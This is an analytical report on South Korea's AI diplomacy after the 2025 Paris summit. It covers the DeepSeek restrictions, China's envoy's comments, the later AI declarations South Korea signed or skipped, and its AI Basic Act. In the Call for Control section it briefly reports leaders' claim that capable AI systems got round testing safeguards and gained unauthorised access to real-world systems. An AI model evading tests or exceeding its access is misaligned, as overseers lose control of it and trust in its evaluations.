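Two days after the summit, China made use of the fact that it and South Korea had both signed the statement. By then South Korean agencies had spent more than a week restricting DeepSeek's chatbot. The trade, foreign and defence ministries limited its use first. Seong, Gu and colleagues (2025) reported on 6 February, in *Ministries restrict DeepSeek’s AI service usage over privacy and data protection concerns*, that the environment and gender equality ministries had followed and that the education ministry had sent an advisory to universities. The country's spy agency had told government bodies to take precautions. The Korea Times' *Chinese envoy emphasizes AI cooperation following DeepSeek debate* said that the science ministry had reportedly issued guidelines discouraging DeepSeek's use in public-sector projects, and that Samsung and SK Group had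 also restricted it.

On 13 February the Chinese ambassador in Seoul, Dai Bing, wrote on X that China, South Korea, France and more than 60 countries and organisations had signed the Paris statement. He said it expressed a shared commitment to the safe, sustainable and equitable development of AI. He added that DeepSeek had "sparked global discussions" and that China would work with South Korea and others towards an "open, inclusive, beneficial and non-discriminatory environment" for AI. Yonhap, whose story LatestLY carried, called this his first public comment since South Korea began restricting DeepSeek.

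Dai's timing and use of the word "non-discriminatory" suggest fairly clearly that Dai was hinting that a country that had just signed up to inclusive AI should not single out a Chinese product. As reported, Dai did not accuse South Korea of breaking the Paris statement or ask it to lift the restrictions. The argument's weakness is that the Paris statement does not contain the word "non-discriminatory", which Dai used to describe what China wanted.

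Neither Yonhap nor The Korea Times reported a Korean reply, but the restrictions got tighter. New downloads of the DeepSeek app stopped in South Korea at 6 p.m. on Saturday 15 February and would resume only once the company complied with the country's privacy law. The regulator announced the suspension the following Monday, according to Reuters' *New downloads of DeepSeek suspended in South Korea, data protection agency says* (2025). The regulator had sent its first questions to DeepSeek in late January and the company had since admitted shortcomings, as VOV World reported, so the suspension should not be read as an answer to Dai. The regulator later found that DeepSeek had sent users' data, including what they typed into the chatbot, to companies in China and the United States without consent, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea*.

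The Paris statement did not prevent any of this. It is non-binding and contains no promise to open markets or treat foreign products equally. The signatories wanted AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy" as well as open and inclusive, and they listed consumer protection among the subjects that governance should cover. They also wrote that countries "must have ownership of their transition strategies" and that open models should comply with national frameworks. That wording easily allows a privacy regulator to enforce its own country's law against a chatbot. To the extent that the defence ministry's restrictions concerned military work, they fall outside the statement, which covers only civil uses.

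China also got some propaganda value from the American absence. *China pursues AI development benefiting all* (Cao, 2025), a front-page article in the state-run China Daily, cited analysts who thought the absence made China's own Global AI Governance Initiative more relevant. The signatures of South Korea, Japan, Canada and Australia each added a little to that propaganda value. But the United States and the United Kingdom had signed the Bletchley Declaration with China in 2023, so signing a statement alongside China was hardly a new concession.

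Hallam reported that Vance had warned in Paris that partnering with authoritarian governments for their cheap technology meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". South Korea's ministries were already treating DeepSeek much as he would have wished, and they continued to do so after their government signed.

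## Which AI declarations South Korea has joined since Paris

South Korea kept signing international texts about AI after February 2025, many of which the United States also signed. But in September and November 2026, two groups of governments published declarations on the severe risks of frontier models and did not name South Korea among the signatories at the time.

| Text | Date | Main aim | South Korea | United States | United Kingdom |
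|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APEC AI Initiative | 1 November 2025 | Spread AI skills, investment and use around the Pacific | Yes | Yes | Not an APEC member |
| Pax Silica Declaration | 12 December 2025 | Secure supply chains for chips, minerals and AI infrastructure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A Coruña declaration on military AI | 5 February 2026 | Keep humans responsible for AI in weapons and military decisions | Yes | No | Yes |
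| New Delhi Declaration | February 2026 | Share the benefits of AI widely | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 21 September 2026 | Mandatory testing, incident reporting, perhaps a new international institution | Not on the list of 21 September | Not on the list | Not on the list |
| Paris Call | 9 November 2026 | Common evaluation of frontier models, accountability, early warnings | Not on the list of 10 November | Not on the list | Yes |
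| Antalya AI pledge | 16 November 2026 | Limit AI's environmental costs and use it against climate change | Said it would join | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

All seven are non-binding. The Call for Control and the Paris Call stayed open to new signatories, so a missing name shows only that a government had not signed by that date.

### New Delhi brings the refusers back

India hosted the fourth summit in the series, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026. According to an official release quoted in The Patriot, a Delhi newspaper, 88 countries and international organisations endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. South Korea, the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Russia were among them. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined within days, bringing the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

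The endorsers agreed on voluntary principles under seven headings, which the Indian hosts called "Chakras", according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*. The headings include access to AI resources, skills, trustworthy AI, energy efficiency and the use of AI in science. This agenda is close to that of the Paris statement. On safety, the endorsers leaned towards voluntary measures led by industry.

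The two governments that had refused to sign in Paris endorsed a similarly broad text a year later. South Korea's own endorsement reveals little, since almost every government with a serious interest in AI also endorsed the text. But South Korea joined both the statement that the United States refused and the one it endorsed, which suggests that South Korea's support for the summit texts doesn't depend much on what the United States does.

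### Agreements with Washington

Signing the Paris statement did no visible damage to South Korea's cooperation with the United States on AI. On 29 October 2025, during Trump's visit to South Korea, the two governments signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, a memorandum of understanding that covers AI, quantum computing, biotechnology and other fields. On AI, they planned to promote exports of American and Korean technology, develop "pro-innovation" policies and have their two AI institutes work together. Britain and Japan had signed similar memoranda in the preceding weeks. Japan had signed the Paris statement and Britain had not, so Washington does not seem to have made staying out of it a condition for these deals.

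Three days later South Korea hosted the leaders' meeting of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) in Gyeongju, where the members, including the United States and China, adopted an AI initiative for 2026 to 2030. The initiative covers economic growth, skills and infrastructure, which are easier for those two governments to agree on than the control of frontier models.

Pax Silica is a more selective group, set up by the US State Department to make AI supply chains, from critical minerals to chips and data centres, less dependent on rivals, especially China, which is not a member. South Korea signed its founding declaration in December 2025 with the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Australia, Singapore and Israel. The group adopted another declaration in June 2026. South Korea makes a large share of the world's memory chips, so it has more at stake in Pax Silica than in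 a statement of principles.

Ten months after signing the Paris statement alongside China, South Korea joined Pax Silica, an American-led group designed largely to keep China out of sensitive supply chains. Its membership also counts against the suspicion that signing the statement meant moving towards China.

### Military AI and the United Nations

Since Paris, South Korea has endorsed another AI declaration without the United States. At a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, about 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a declaration on the responsible use of the technology, including South Korea and the United Kingdom but not the United States or China. South Korea had hosted the previous summit in the series, in September 2024, which gave it a reason to keep the series going.

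As well as signing declarations, South Korea has written a UN resolution on military AI with the Netherlands. The UN adopted it for the third year running in 2026, according to the Korean Culture and Information Service's *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*. The service, which is part of the South Korean government, described it as the UN's only resolution on the military use of AI. The resolution does not follow from the Paris statement, which covers only civil uses.

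In August 2025 the UN General Assembly fulfilled the firmest promise in the Paris statement by setting up the scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI governance. Its members had agreed to do so before the Paris summit.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, and Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, launched the Call for Control on 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered at the UN in New York. They wrote that capable AI systems had recently got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. The full text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), has three requests:

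- companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and evaluation by independent experts who have enough access to judge the risks;
- governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and make sure that countries in every region have access to trusted evaluation;
- UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

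The last request revives the thresholds that ministers had planned to work on in Seoul. It also resembles the new international AI body under the UN that President Yoon supported at Bletchley. Given this record, South Korea was a natural signatory.

The list published that day has leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission, but nobody from South Korea. The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and France are also missing. Of the ten countries that adopted the Seoul Declaration in 2024, only Australia, Canada, Germany and Singapore appear. According to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026), support grew to 26 countries within four days, still without the United States or China. The list of 21 September therefore can't show whether South Korea joined later.

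Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States would have no part in a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). South Korean President Lee Jae Myung, elected after Yoon's removal, spoke in the same debate. Many other speakers discussed safeguards and control, but Lee focused on the danger that the benefits of AI would be shared unevenly. He said AI would deepen inequality "unless we are properly prepared for it".

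Lee's speech is decent evidence of what he wanted to emphasise that day, but it isn't evidence that he had turned the Call down. Even taken together with his absence from the list, it doesn't show that his government cares more about access than about severe risks. A leader can worry about inequality and also endorse mandatory testing. The Call's own supporters wanted stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI".

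The Call's supporters kept campaigning afterwards. At a UN special summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, the Finnish minister Lulu Ranne said the meeting had heeded the Call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026).

### The Paris Call

The Paris Call is easy to confuse with the 2025 Paris statement, especially because the Dutch government published the Call as the "Paris Declaration", a name some newspapers had given the statement. The French presidency's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Canadian prime minister's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) both use "Paris Call".

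The two differ greatly in substance because the Paris Call deals directly with dangerous capabilities. Its signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with particular attention to cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format and to share information about serious incidents. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. The companies that signed promised to disclose their models' known risks and to build mechanisms for shutting models down, even during training and internal use.

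The signatories also named the Frontier Safety Commitments that companies made in Seoul as part of the groundwork. South Korea has not signed the text, although the text credits South Korea's own summit and takes up that summit's most important unfinished business.

The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine signatory governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. South Korea is not among them. Britain's signature is consistent with its 2025 objections, since the declaration deals with security and is more practical about governance. Nine companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Naver and Samsung Electronics, the two Korean companies that made the Seoul commitments, did not sign, but neither did Google or Meta.

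There is no public record of whether France invited South Korea, and the South Korean government does not seem to have given a reason for its absence. A quarrel with France is unlikely, because Lee made a state visit to Paris in September and agreed with President Macron to deepen cooperation on AI, according to The Korea Times' *Korea, France expand cooperation on military info, logistics, defense industry* (2026). Deference to Washington is possible but looks like a weak explanation, because Japan and Britain are at least as close to the United States and both signed.

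The best explanation may be that the first names largely reflect who took part in a particular meeting, since the signatories referred to "today's discussions". Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) reported that an earlier list had only six governments, without Japan, Sierra Leone or the United Kingdom, and that the Canadian government said more could join. Fifteen of the 20 countries on the September list for the Call for Control, including Germany, Australia and Singapore, are also missing from the Paris Call, which does not show that they oppose testing frontier models.

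South Korea may also take part in some of the work without signing. The signatories want to use the existing international network of AI institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and South Korea's AI safety institute is a member.

### The Antalya pledge

The last text is the *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge*, on AI and the climate. Türkiye, which presided over the COP31 climate talks in Antalya, launched it with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technology, on 16 November 2026. The signatories declare an ambition to make AI "sustainably powered, efficiently designed, transparently measured and available to all". They note that electricity consumption by AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025.

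South Korea's climate and science ministries were still negotiating over the pledge in the last days before the launch and decided only on 12 November, as Kim Eun-jae's *한국도 'AI 서약' 동참키로* (2026) reported in the newspaper Segye Ilbo. The next day, the government told Türkiye and the ITU that it would join. That message is the firmest evidence of South Korea's participation, but it is a statement of intent and does not confirm that the country is on the final list.

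Joining would demand little of South Korea, because the pledge is voluntary and creates no new obligations, although ITU (2026) described the signatories as committing to "measurable actions". Companies, cities and research institutes can also sign. The launch attracted 80 endorsements and 271 individual commitments, according to a UN News report in allAfrica's *COP31 Enters Decisive Week As Climate Talks Face Political Test* (2026), so the pledge's practical value depends on what each signatory promised.

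This text is the closest in the table to the energy section of the Paris statement and to the case that Yoo Sang-im, then science minister, made in Paris. It is a little surprising that two ministries did not agree on it until four days before the launch. Segye Ilbo's account does not explain why they took so long.

### What the AI Basic Act requires

South Korea's binding rules on AI are in a domestic law, the AI Basic Act. Parliament passed it on 26 December 2024, more than six weeks before the Paris summit, so the Paris statement can't have caused it. The act took effect on 22 January 2026.

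Much of it is about promoting the industry, through support for research, training data, data centres and smaller companies. The duties for companies fall into three main groups:

- Companies must tell users in advance when a product relies on generative AI or on "high-impact" AI, and must label AI-generated content, with clear notice of realistic deepfakes.
- Companies that provide high-impact AI, in areas such as health care, hiring, loans and energy supply, must manage the risks, explain important results where technically feasible, and keep a human in charge.
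- Developers of the largest models must identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life and have a system for responding to safety incidents. The threshold is 10^26 floating-point operations, a measure of the total computation used in training, together with further criteria.

Large foreign companies without an office in South Korea must also appoint a local representative. The science ministry can investigate companies and order them to correct violations. Fines go up to 30 million won (roughly 20,000 dollars), which is trivial for the companies that train frontier models. The ministry also announced a grace period of at least a year, so the first fines could not come before January 2027. This in effect gave the industry the suspension of fines that Financial News had called for in 2025.

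The third group of duties overlaps with the Call for Control and the Paris Call. South Korea legally requires risk management for the largest models, which many signatories of those two texts do not. But its law does not require independent testing before a model's release, the central request of the Call for Control, and the penalties are weak. South Korea's absence from the two lists of signatories is therefore a poor guide to how it regulates frontier models.

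Among the aims in the six Paris priorities, the law does most for transparency, safety and innovation. It imposes no duties on companies concerning energy use or market concentration.

### Low-power chips and new data centres

In Paris, Yoo had proposed tackling the energy problem with efficient Korean chips, which the government would use in its National AI Computing Center. No company bid in either of two tenders for the center in mid-2025, partly because the state wanted a majority stake and a growing share of Korean-made chips. The government then relaxed both conditions, and a group led by Samsung SDS bid with a site in Haenam, in the south-west.

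Meanwhile, South Korea was building on a much larger scale with American chips. On 31 October 2025 Nvidia announced plans to supply more than 260,000 processors to the South Korean government, Samsung, SK Group, Hyundai and Naver. Korean start-ups such as Rebellions and FuriosaAI make chips designed to run AI models on less power, and the electronics company LG approved FuriosaAI's chips for its own models in 2025, but these chips are a small part of the expansion. The government's chip policy is consistent with the Paris statement's aim of sustainable AI, though it predates the statement. The number of new processors works against that aim, since even efficient data centres need a great deal of electricity.

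### President Lee's Global AI Hub

Abroad, Lee has been most active on access to AI. He issued his own AI declaration in San Francisco in July 2026, and in his UN speech that September he said South Korea would establish a global AI hub. The hub would bring together international organisations, development banks, companies and universities to apply AI to problems such as climate change, health and food security.

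The proposed hub resembles the public-interest platform announced in Paris, which South Korea did not help to found. Both are supposed to direct money and expertise to uses of AI that the market might neglect, but South Korea would host the hub and have a large say in what it does. Xinhua's account of the speech does not mention the Paris statement, and a government that wants to become one of the world's leading AI powers hardly needed that statement to want to host an international institution.
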